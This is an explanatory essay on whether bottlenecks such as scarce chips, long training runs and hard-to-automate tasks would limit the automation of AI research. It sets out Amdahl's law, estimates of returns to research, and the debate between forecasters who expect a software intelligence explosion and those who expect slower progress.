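# Bottlenecks to automating AI research, and whether a company seeking profit would work around them

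## How AI research is done and what counts as a bottleneck

Automating AI research means giving AI systems the work of improving AI, from writing code to choosing research questions. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable general-purpose models, already give part of this work to their models. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with software tools) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. A better model can do more of the research, which in turn yields a better model. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Some researchers now expect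 something like it. Others expect the loop to run into a bottleneck, meaning an input or step that limits overall progress however much the others improve.

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the building. Writers disagree about how much human involvement the name allows. AISI reserves it for full automation, with no human intervention needed. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, uses it more broadly, for AI systems that contribute to their own improvement. Recursive self-improvement has arguably begun in this broader sense, but not in AISI's, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs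 its own successors.

A software intelligence explosion is a more specific forecast, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips fixed. The research group Forethought, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), distinguishes this software loop from two others, in which AI systems design better chips or robots build more chip factories. Forethought puts the main lag in the software loop at about three months, the time needed to train a new top model. New chip designs take many months to reach data centres, and new factories take years. Forecasters hold the stock of chips fixed to examine whether software alone could sustain the acceleration, though they don't expect the stock to stay fixed in practice.

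The answer matters because a fast loop could outrun the people who test AI systems and the governments that regulate them. They have years to adapt if a bottleneck will hold the loop to a modest pace, but may have months if it won't. AISI warns that a speed-up could outpace the ability to measure what new systems can do, assess their risks and test safeguards. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it judged that recent progress had already outpaced several practices for managing risk. The newest models may also do their research inside a company for some time before outsiders see them. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 25 AI experts, in which 23 thought that an intelligence explosion could follow once AI systems do the research, and 20 called the risk "severe and urgent". ITPro's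 *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* quotes the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, telling a parliamentary committee that the world is nearing "a dangerous tipping point".

### One turn of the cycle

Two kinds of employee drive the research at most leading AI companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build datasets. The two jobs overlap a good deal.

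Suppose a scientist suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if the hardest material came late in training instead of being scattered throughout. She has thirty such hunches and time to test three. She chooses among them by reading, remembering what failed last year, and arguing with colleagues. This takes almost no computing power, but a bad choice may waste weeks of machine time later. Researchers call the underlying skill research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are in.

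Next she designs a test. A full-size training run occupies large data centres for months, so she plans a proxy experiment, a small or short experiment that predicts what would happen in the large run. She will train three small models of increasing size, each once with the old ordering and once with the new, for six runs in all. For data, she needs mathematical text sorted by difficulty, and test problems that do not appear in the training text. If no such collection exists, somebody has to write it, buy it or generate it with another model.

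Next, an engineer, or an AI agent supervised by one, changes the code that feeds text to the model and checks that nothing else has changed. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts rapid automation on the premise that much of AI research amounts to software engineering. That premise is clearly right for this stage, where companies report the most automation so far.

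The six runs now join a queue for chips. They need experiment compute, which is the computing power a company uses to test research ideas. Final training runs and serving users draw on the same chips, so every experiment displaces some other use. Once the runs start, everyone waits, in this example for a week. Writing code faster doesn't shorten that wait, but catching a bug beforehand avoids a second one.

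The new ordering performs better at the two smaller model sizes but worse at the largest. That could be noise, a mistake in the code, or a real benefit that fades as models grow. The scientist can repeat the runs, which takes more chips and another week, study the models' answers for clues, or drop the idea. People still make most of these decisions.

If the finding holds up, it goes onto a list of changes for the company's next large training run. That run begins with a long "pretraining" phase, in which the model acquires most of its abilities from a vast body of text, followed by a shorter fine-tuning phase, which adjusts its behaviour and sharpens particular skills. Errors at this stage are very expensive, so the company wants good evidence before it adds anything. Small runs can provide much of that evidence. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less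 than a thousandth of the computing power, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). But some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit appears or grows only at large training scale, so small runs can miss them. The large run produces a better model, which helps with the next round of research ideas.

The cycle above excludes supporting work such as raising money, hiring, and buying and maintaining hardware. A company could automate the whole cycle and still be delayed by this other work, for example while waiting for a building permit.

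### Slower, capped or late

Someone has proposed a bottleneck at each stage. Toner and colleagues list computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, and the data a model would need to be useful outside AI research. The business outlet Inc. Russia gives a similar list in its report on a letter that AISI's leadership sent to Burnham in November 2026: scarce computing power, a shortage of new training data, and AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

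People who agree on the list of bottlenecks can still disagree about what they are predicting, because "bottleneck" covers three different forecasts. In a made-up example, a loop without bottlenecks makes research ten times as fast within a year and keeps accelerating. A bottleneck *slows* the loop if research is only five times as fast after a year but is still accelerating. It *caps* the loop if research can never go more than three times as fast, whatever happens elsewhere. It *delays* the loop if very little happens for four years, and research then speeds up tenfold within a year and keeps accelerating. The difference matters to anyone planning a safety test or a law, because an explosion can still happen after a delay but not under a cap.

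Long training runs could do any of the three. If each new model needs three months of training and nothing can shorten that, there can be at most four generations a year, which caps the pace unless each generation is a bigger leap than the last. In an example from Forethought, better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, and a company uses part of that gain to make runs a third as long and the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system. If this happens repeatedly, the runs keep getting shorter, so Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Runs could also shorten more slowly than the rest of the work does, which would slow the loop throughout.

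A sceptic who points out that training takes months has shown that the loop cannot start instantly. To establish a cap, the sceptic must also show that the runs cannot be shortened, or that shorter runs would not yield better models. Likewise, an optimist who names a workaround must also show that it is good enough to lift the cap. Forethought states that limited chips and long training runs will slow progress, but argues that an explosion may happen anyway. These claims are consistent, though either can mislead when quoted alone.

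### Amdahl's law

Most arguments for a cap lean on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl. It concerns a job with several parts, only some of which get faster. If a share *p* of the job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A hypothetical research cycle takes 100 days, with 70 spent on thinking, coding and analysis and 30 spent waiting for chips to finish running experiments. If AI systems did the 70 days' work 20 times faster, it would take 3.5 days, but the waiting would still take 30. The cycle would then last 33.5 days, a speed-up of about 3 times (100/33.5). Even if the 70 days' work took no time at all, the cycle would still last 30 days, so the speed-up could not exceed about 3.3 times.

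The example also shows how soon further increases in AI speed add little. Waiting was 30% of the old cycle and is about 90% of the new one. Making the AI systems another ten times faster, to 200 times the human pace, would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.0 to 3.3. Halving the wait instead would raise it to 5.4. A company in this position has good reason to stop buying faster coders and work on shortening the 30-day wait.

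The arithmetic is correct, but its application to research can be disputed because the formula assumes a fixed job, in which the steps follow one another, their shares are known in advance, and the same number of cycles buys the same amount of progress. Forethought gives several reasons why plentiful AI labour might break that last assumption. It could remove design flaws before an experiment starts, stop a run as soon as the answer is clear, extract more from each result, and choose better experiments. Progress could then exceed the 3.3-fold limit on cycle speed. In the invented example, if better choices halved the number of cycles that a discovery needs, discoveries would come about six times as fast, even though each cycle was still only three times as fast.

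The job can also grow as parts of it are automated. Toner and colleagues report that participants in their workshop often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. In one picture, the "expanding pie", researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of human contribution as AI systems take over some activities. Progress might still be very rapid, but people would stay central to it. In another, named after Amdahl's law, some activities are never automated, and they keep overall progress to a manageable pace. In the explosive picture, the activities that are hard to automate today only delay progress. They are automated soon afterwards because faster research has gone into automating them.

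Under this law, anyone who cites a large speed-up in coding as evidence of a large speed-up in research must also say what happened to the rest of the research process.

### Complements and substitutes

The argument over Amdahl's law depends on an economic question about how well one input can replace another. Two inputs are complements if more of one helps little without more of the other. For example, a second bus driver helps little when there is only one bus. Inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as when a warehouse can move the same boxes with either more workers or more forklifts.

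Research labour and experiment compute could be complements or substitutes. A company with a thousand researchers might suddenly gain a million AI researchers but no more chips. If progress comes only from running experiments, and the thousand already used every chip, most of the AI researchers will have to wait for chips, which makes labour and chips complements. But the AI researchers might instead work out on paper which experiments are pointless, rewrite the training code so that each experiment needs half the chips, or turn to methods that need few chips, such as better instructions for existing models. To that extent, their labour substitutes for chips.

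Whether a chip shortage slows progress or caps it depends on how easily labour can replace chips. If the two are strong complements, adding labour to a fixed stock of chips brings smaller and smaller gains, and total progress per month approaches a ceiling. If they are good substitutes, the shortage slows progress but doesn't cap it. Amdahl's law, as people usually apply it, is an extreme case of complements, since no amount of coding can replace time spent waiting for experiments. Real inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists measure how easily one replaces the other with the elasticity of substitution. Much of the disagreement over scarce computing power is about the value of this elasticity.

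### Returns to research

In a software intelligence explosion, research would keep accelerating as improved systems improved their successors. Automation could instead make research five times as fast and leave it at that pace, or the pace could fall back. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore models the initial speed-up separately from what follows it. Amdahl's law applies to the size of the initial speed-up. What follows depends on what Forethought calls returns to software research, or *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

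Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up the search for the next improvement. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so the next one takes more work. Forethought illustrates how these two effects compete with a toy model that measures research in papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the third takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. If the number of papers needed instead grows by half with each doubling, the second doubling takes three papers and a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

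Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce. If the next doubling takes exactly twice as much work, twice as many workers finish it in the same time, so progress holds a steady pace and *r* = 1. If it takes more than twice the work, each doubling takes longer than the last, and *r* is below 1. If it takes less than twice the work, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *r* is above 1. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, and with twice the workforce, it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

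| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain), if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 54 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | about 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 6 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | under 3 months |

Software can still improve a lot if *r* is below 1. Forethought calls that case a "fizzle", but it calculates that at *r* = 0.7, with a first doubling in one month, software would become about 30 times as efficient in a bit under a year. An observer would learn little from the early months about whether *r* is above or below 1, because after three doublings, a loop with *r* = 1.2 is less than a month ahead of one with *r* = 0.8.

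The model is deliberately simple. It has a fixed stock of chips and no loss from working in parallel, though a million researchers would presumably duplicate some of one another's work. It also keeps *r* constant. Taken literally, any value above 1 then gives infinite progress in a finite time, which nobody believes. There must be some limit to what a given stock of chips can do, and *r* has to fall towards zero as software nears that limit. Forethought sees no good reason to think the limit lies just above the level of the first systems able to automate the research.

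A shortage of chips can affect this model in two ways. If it makes every doubling take twice as long, the loop is slower but still accelerates. If it slows each doubling more than the last, because each new improvement needs more experiments and there aren't enough chips to run them, it lowers *r* itself, and a loop that would have accelerated may slow down instead. Past data cannot easily rule out this more serious case, because researchers found their improvements in years when their supply of chips was also growing. Forethought's best guess for *r* was roughly 1 to 4 before it allowed for this effect, and 0.5 to 2 once it assumed a fixed stock of chips.

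## The view that bottlenecks will hold

People who expect the bottlenecks to hold mostly accept that AI systems are already useful in research. They argue that enough parts of research will resist automation to prevent a runaway loop in which AI systems speed up their own improvement. They developed much of their case in response to *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research within a few years and then far surpass people at every kind of mental work.

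### A bet against Amdahl's law

The forecast behind the scenario first estimates how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone without help from AI and without more chips, then divides that time by the speed-up expected from AI systems. Steve Newman (2025) collected the median estimates in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, and they are in the second and third columns below. The last column uses Amdahl's law to calculate the largest share of the original work that could stay at human speed without preventing that speed-up, if everything else took no time.

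| Milestone | Human-only time from the milestone before | Speed-up once reached | Most work that could stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (does any coding task the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply) | 2.5 to 6 years | 5 times | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher (does the best researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies) | 3.4 years | 25 times | 4% |
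| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best researcher) | 19 years | 250 times | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence (much better than the best person at every mental task) | 95 years | 2,000 times | 0.05% |

The time to a superhuman coder starts when AI systems match the best human coders on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Unlike the later figures, it includes recent growth in computing power. The three stages from the superhuman coder onwards would take humans alone about 117 years. Even if each stage gets only the speed-up available at its start, AI systems would finish all three in under two years (3.4/5 + 19/25 + 95/250 ≈ 1.8).

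Newman objected that at 2,000 times the human pace, only 0.05% of the work can stay at its old speed, which is about one hour in a 2,000-hour working year. He doubted that anyone could find and accelerate every detail so thoroughly, since engineers speeding up ordinary computer systems often find, at gains as small as twofold, that the remaining slow parts limit further gains (Amdahl's law).

He also thought the forecast took too narrow a view of the work. Besides designing and running experiments, somebody has to collect and clean data, write tests, look after training runs, check for safety problems and try the model informally to see whether it feels right. As models spread into law or business planning, each field may need its own experts to produce training material and judge the results. If nobody can reliably tell good output from bad on some subjective task, faster progress elsewhere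 won't improve the model much at that task.

The scenario had already answered this objection. In its example, implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster, so speeding up everything else can at most double the pace of research. Like Forethought, the scenario argued that choosing better experiments could take research past that limit. Newman accepted that good choices can make up for slow implementation in this simple case, but he doubted that every bottleneck has such a remedy. He added that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI systems will probably acquire long after they can carry experiments out. If so, better choices would come too late to provide the large early speed-ups that the forecast needs.

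His other two objections concerned the evidence. Most measurements of AI progress come from self-contained tasks that are easy to mark, and AI systems are probably easiest to train on those tasks. Complicated projects also tend to take longer than their planners expect, even when the planners allow for this.

### The reply about definitions

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who did not co-write the scenario, replied that Newman had misread the milestones. On Greenblatt's reading, each milestone refers to the weakest skill that would otherwise hold research back, so a system that codes brilliantly but chooses experiments badly is not yet a superhuman AI researcher. Once a system qualifies, no hard-to-automate research task remains to limit the speedup under Amdahl's law. Comments from Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland appeared to support this reading.

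An example from the same discussion shows how much depends on the definition. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI systems bring no real improvement in ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can never go more than 100 times as fast. If the systems are instead as good as people at those ten activities and work 30 times faster, the limit rises to 3,000 times. But speed helps little when the systems do an activity badly, and thousands of fast AI systems that choose poor experiments may be less useful than one person with good judgment about which to run.

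Newman largely accepted the correction. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he withdrew his expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He also said he might now expect the milestones themselves to take longer to reach.

The reply is right about the definitions, but a definition doesn't make the weakest skill easier to automate. It moves the bottleneck from after the milestone to before it, so Newman's cap becomes a delay of unknown length. Lifland's own comments suggest the delay could be substantial. He pointed out that coding jobs lasting months are often vague and offer few intermediate results to check, so he expected AI systems to master them only shortly before other hard-to-judge work. Newman inferred that a true superhuman coder would be close to a general human-level intelligence. People would have to build the first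 such coder without a superhuman coder's help.

The definitions also hold the supply of chips fixed. Newman's critics in the comments agreed that scarce computing power could matter a great deal, though they thought that much better researchers might get far more out of each chip. One of them thought the scenario's speed-ups were too high and expected a somewhat slower acceleration. Newman remained unsure whether such speed-ups were possible with roughly fixed supplies of chips, human-made data and human experts. He suggested watching how many kinds of research activity AI helps with. His objections would be weaker if AI gave modest help with a steadily growing range of activities, and stronger if it gave dramatic help that stayed confined to a few.

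### Friction in the loop

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues from his daily work training language models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) names three conditions for a runaway loop of self-improvement. Models must be able to keep improving their successors, each generation must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects models to become central to their own development, but he expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He thinks progress will look, in hindsight, more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

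The first source of friction is that AI systems can automate too narrow a range of research. AI agents can already use Autoresearch, a tool released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, to work on lowering a model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. But people do not always find a model with a lower loss more useful. The best researchers make many improvements work together, which Lambert considers a very different skill from improving one number. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of fine-tuning a leading model well lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at anything else. During his doctorate, researchers had similar hopes for AutoML, a set of methods for automatically searching for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

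Lambert's *State of play of AI progress* (2025), an earlier response to *AI 2027*, gives an example of what such a search can miss. While building the model Tülu 3, he and his colleagues added a small set of artificial examples that taught it to follow instructions. The model's mathematics and reasoning also improved. Lambert calls this a lucky find. An agent told to raise the mathematics score would have had no obvious reason to try adding those examples.

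*Lossy self-improvement* gives diminishing returns from parallel work as its second source of friction. Copies of similar models tend to suggest similar solutions, and somebody has to direct them. In Lambert's example, a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. He expects AI systems to have the same difficulty directing other agents, so handing supervision to them would not remove it. The judgement of the best few researchers and the time needed to run experiments would still determine how fast research moves.

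The third is the politics of resources. Leaders at AI companies decide which projects get chips, and they must keep enough for paying customers. The improvements AI systems make today use less than a million dollars of computing power a day. Lambert doubts that a company would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth and let them run the research from end to end. He considers this the smallest of the three but expects it to last however good the models become.

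Together, these losses could turn a large gain in coding into a small gain in progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI-written code lets a team run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Half of the extra experiments repeat ideas the team has already tried, so the number of new results rises by only 50%. The senior researchers can check and combine only 20% more results than before, so the model improves about 20% faster. The next turn of the loop then starts from that 20% gain rather than from a doubling. Lambert says that better engineering brings "fixed improvements" in the rate and scale of experiments, meaning a speedup that doesn't keep growing by itself.

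Lambert's argument is persuasive about current systems because he knows the work he describes at first hand. It is weaker as a forecast because he assumes that intuition and managing complexity will remain human strengths. A reader made this point in a comment under his 2025 essay. *AI 2027* already assumes that automating coding alone would speed up research only fivefold, and the commenter expected about threefold. The larger speed-ups begin only when AI systems can also do the messy work that Lambert describes. The commenter guessed that human researchers with a fixed stock of chips would need three to ten years to get from automated coding to systems that can do that work too. Lambert gives no figure, but his argument implies a longer wait.

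### Naam's estimate of the shortfall

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI systems did all the research without people. His estimate appeared in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog.

With a shortfall of that size, each improvement could be much smaller than the last. A loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. Suppose that automation brings a first improvement of 10 units, and that each improvement leads to another one-fifth its size. The next improvements are 2 units and 0.4 units, and the total never exceeds 12.5. If each is instead one-tenth the size of the last, the total levels off just above 11. The loop would have to be five times stronger in the first case, or ten times stronger in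 the second, to add another 10 units on every turn. If it were stronger still, the improvements would grow.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the evidence that Naam offered. In OpenAI's data, AI systems automated only short pieces of research. Each increase in AI capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and further acceleration would need exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress had begun to accelerate.

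The estimate depends most on how quickly the returns to research diminish. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that they diminish at every step of improving AI, and that full autonomy would not change this. He also thinks running millions of copies would not overcome the problem, because extra copies help more with solving many problems quickly than with solving harder ones. But measurements made while people directed the research may be a poor guide to what happens when AI systems direct it. Naam says the conclusion should change as the data change.

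A calculation like this may also fit its curve on the wrong axes. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five more points on the index correspond to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can complete. Suppose that each five-point gain required a company to double its research spending. Returns would diminish steeply if measured in points, because each gain would cost twice as much as the last, but they would be constant if measured in task length, because twice the spending would buy tasks twice as long. The same data would therefore suggest a loop that soon fades when plotted in points, but might not when plotted in task length.

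The strength of the loop depends on how much more research a better model gets done, which neither index points nor task length measures directly. Lambert's expectation of straight-line progress also depends on the choice of scale, since a straight line in index points is an exponential curve in task length.

Naam's first post also came out two months before the most detailed outside study of an AI company. That study, published in November 2026 by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, as quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*. If that is correct, Naam's observation that progress had not accelerated no longer holds for Anthropic. His calculation could still be right, because a loop can speed up research once without continuing to accelerate it.

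### The economists' weakest link

Economists have a more general version of this argument. Charles Jones of Stanford University has long studied production in which the weakest links limit output, and has applied the idea to AI. As with Amdahl's law, automating most tasks in an economy or a laboratory may raise output less than expected if the remaining tasks are still slow and necessary.

The standard formula makes it possible to calculate the ceiling. Suppose that output depends on many equally important tasks, and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below 1, so that the tasks are complements. If AI systems do a share *p* of the tasks without limit and the rest stay as they were, then

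highest possible output, compared with the start = (1 / (1 − *p*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is about 2 times the original output if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.25, 10 times if it is 0.5, and 10,000 times if it is 0.8. All these ceilings would be higher if people whose tasks had been automated moved to the remaining ones. The remaining tasks therefore limit output, but the limit may be too high to matter. A sceptic needs evidence both that some research tasks will resist automation and that other tasks are poor substitutes for them.

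The formula also shows why the last few tasks matter. If σ is 0.5, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the ceiling from 10 times to 100 times. At 100% the formula has no ceiling, though chips or training time may still impose one. This is the economic version of the dispute between Newman and Greenblatt. Weak links hold back a partly automated laboratory, but that is little evidence about a laboratory in which AI systems can do everything.

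According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI has been advancing faster, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. Using a model of the loop, they conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This suggests a lower value of *r*, the returns to research, but not necessarily one below 1.

### Fast progress without a runaway

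None of these writers expects AI to stall. Lambert predicts "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, and thinks AI could soon replace most remote workers, a common informal definition of human-level AI. Naam expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology has. He thinks it is already superhuman at games such as chess and Go, and will become superhuman in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming.

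They are also open about their uncertainty. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. Newman wrote that he finds the largest speed-ups hard to believe, but that his intuition might be wrong. He conceded that the surprising pace of recent years counts against his rule that projects take longer than planned.

Lambert and Naam dispute that the progress will feed on itself without limit. Lambert expects AI systems to make companies much better at improving models along known lines, but doubts that these systems will find the next fundamentally new approach. Naam expects AI systems to improve themselves without human help at some point. He doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence unless a person or an AI system first made a major conceptual breakthrough.

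## The view that bottlenecks will slow progress but not stop it accelerating

Some critics of Newman, Lambert and Naam agree with them that scarce chips, long training runs and awkward tasks would slow a self-improving loop, but argue that the loop could keep accelerating because better AI systems would keep reducing these obstacles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case in March 2025, in Forethought's paper on whether automation would cause a software intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gave it wider backing. Its 22 co-authors include Eth and Davidson, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They judged the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but consistent with an intelligence explosion.

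### From automated labour to acceleration

Eth and Davidson start from the point when AI systems can do everything a remote employee does in AI software research, and they assume the stock of chips stays fixed after that.

There would be many of these systems from the start, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, and a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a top model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected many millions within a few years. The first such systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But efficiency gains would reduce the time needed, so Eth and Davidson expected AI labour to exceed human labour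 many times over soon afterwards.

More labour speeds up the search for better software. Eth and Davidson estimated that software efficiency had recently been doubling about every six months, which falls between their doubling times of eight months for training language models and about four for running them. They guessed that the new workforce might cut the overall doubling time to a month or two.

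The resulting software expands the AI workforce again on the same chips, and progress accelerates if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. Eth and Davidson include both efficiency gains and new abilities in *r*. They count an improvement as one doubling if it raises AI output as much as running twice as many copies would. They think new abilities have contributed more than efficiency gains, so an *r* measured from efficiency alone would be too low.

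Eth and Davidson set aside the objection from Amdahl's law by starting from full automation, much as Greenblatt did in his reply to Newman. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could lead to an explosion even while some tasks remain unautomated, but they add that data are lacking on which tasks those would be.

### Where the estimates of r come from

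Estimating *r* requires the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. If efficiency doubled seven times while effort doubled five times, *r* would be 7/5, or 1.4. Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition is also 1.4. Epoch compared the growth in training efficiency between 2012 and 2022 with the growth in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of the fields Epoch studied.

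Eth and Davidson also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an *r* of about 4. They warned readers to be especially cautious about this figure. Their overall range of 1 to 4 also allows for improvements made after the main training phase and for new abilities, each of which they thought might double the estimate.

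None of Epoch's early estimates came from language models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes that the medians above 1 were not statistically significant, so the true values could easily be below 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the work to language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field and compared it with the field's average rate of software progress. Their central estimates of *r* were about 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models, with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) also above 1. Chan and colleagues, who give the range of these estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times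 as fast as today within about a year and a half.

Paper counts are a poor measure of effort, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. For example, a count of language papers misses the computer vision research that contributed much to residual connections, a way of linking a network's layers that language models depend on. They therefore also used a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. Computing spend doubled about 1.9 times a year, staff 1.2 times and software efficiency 1.6 times. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research input, as they estimated from its share of spending, total input doubled about 1.7 times a year, which implies an *r* just under 1. This measure also omits research outside OpenAI, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate of *r*. They had only average rates for software progress, so they had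 to assume it was steady.

A more serious problem is that all these estimates come from years when the supply of chips was growing. Ho and Whitfill calculated that if the supply is fixed, labour can partly replace chips, and chips count for two-thirds of research input, each estimate of *r* falls to a third of its value. Their figure for language models drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, and all the others also fall below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had already warned that the simple model overstates the case for acceleration if progress depends on experiments that need almost as much computing power even with better software. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 is therefore much weaker evidence about research with a fixed supply of chips.

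Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used a measure more relevant to the loop. He divided growth in efficiency, mainly the efficiency of running models, by growth in staff at leading companies. The efficiency of running models determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. His estimate is 1.07, barely above the threshold. His model leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments.

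| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% or 95% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Epoch AI, in Tadepalli |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | not given | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | not given | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 | not given | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
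| Computer vision, from paper counts | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
| Language models, from paper counts | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill, in Tadepalli |
| Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

In a Forethought paper published in August 2025, Davidson and Houlden used the argument to forecast how quick and big an intelligence explosion would be. They estimated about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress within four months at about 40% and 10%.

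A year of progress here means the amount made in a year at the recent pace, with chips and software both improving. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements. They assume that the company has fully automated its research, gets no more chips and never stops for safety checks or legal advice.

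Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing its inputs each time from ranges they considered plausible. One input is the jump in speed when full automation arrives. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Five AI researchers surveyed about this scenario expected overall progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast. A simple calculation gave a speed-up of 15 times for software progress. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 5.5, because labour is only half of the research input, and having 30 times as many workers contributes only 2.8, because they also duplicate one another's efforts. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

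For *r* they used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which they reached by adjusting the image-recognition estimate:

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Further improvements come after the main training phase | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get the easy discoveries that come with larger hardware | 1.7 |
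| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The two upward steps almost triple the estimate, but they have less evidence behind them than the starting figure. Without them, the same proportional deductions would reduce 1.4 to about 0.4. Davidson and Houlden also estimated 1 to 2 from running efficiency alone, but without making the deductions for chips.

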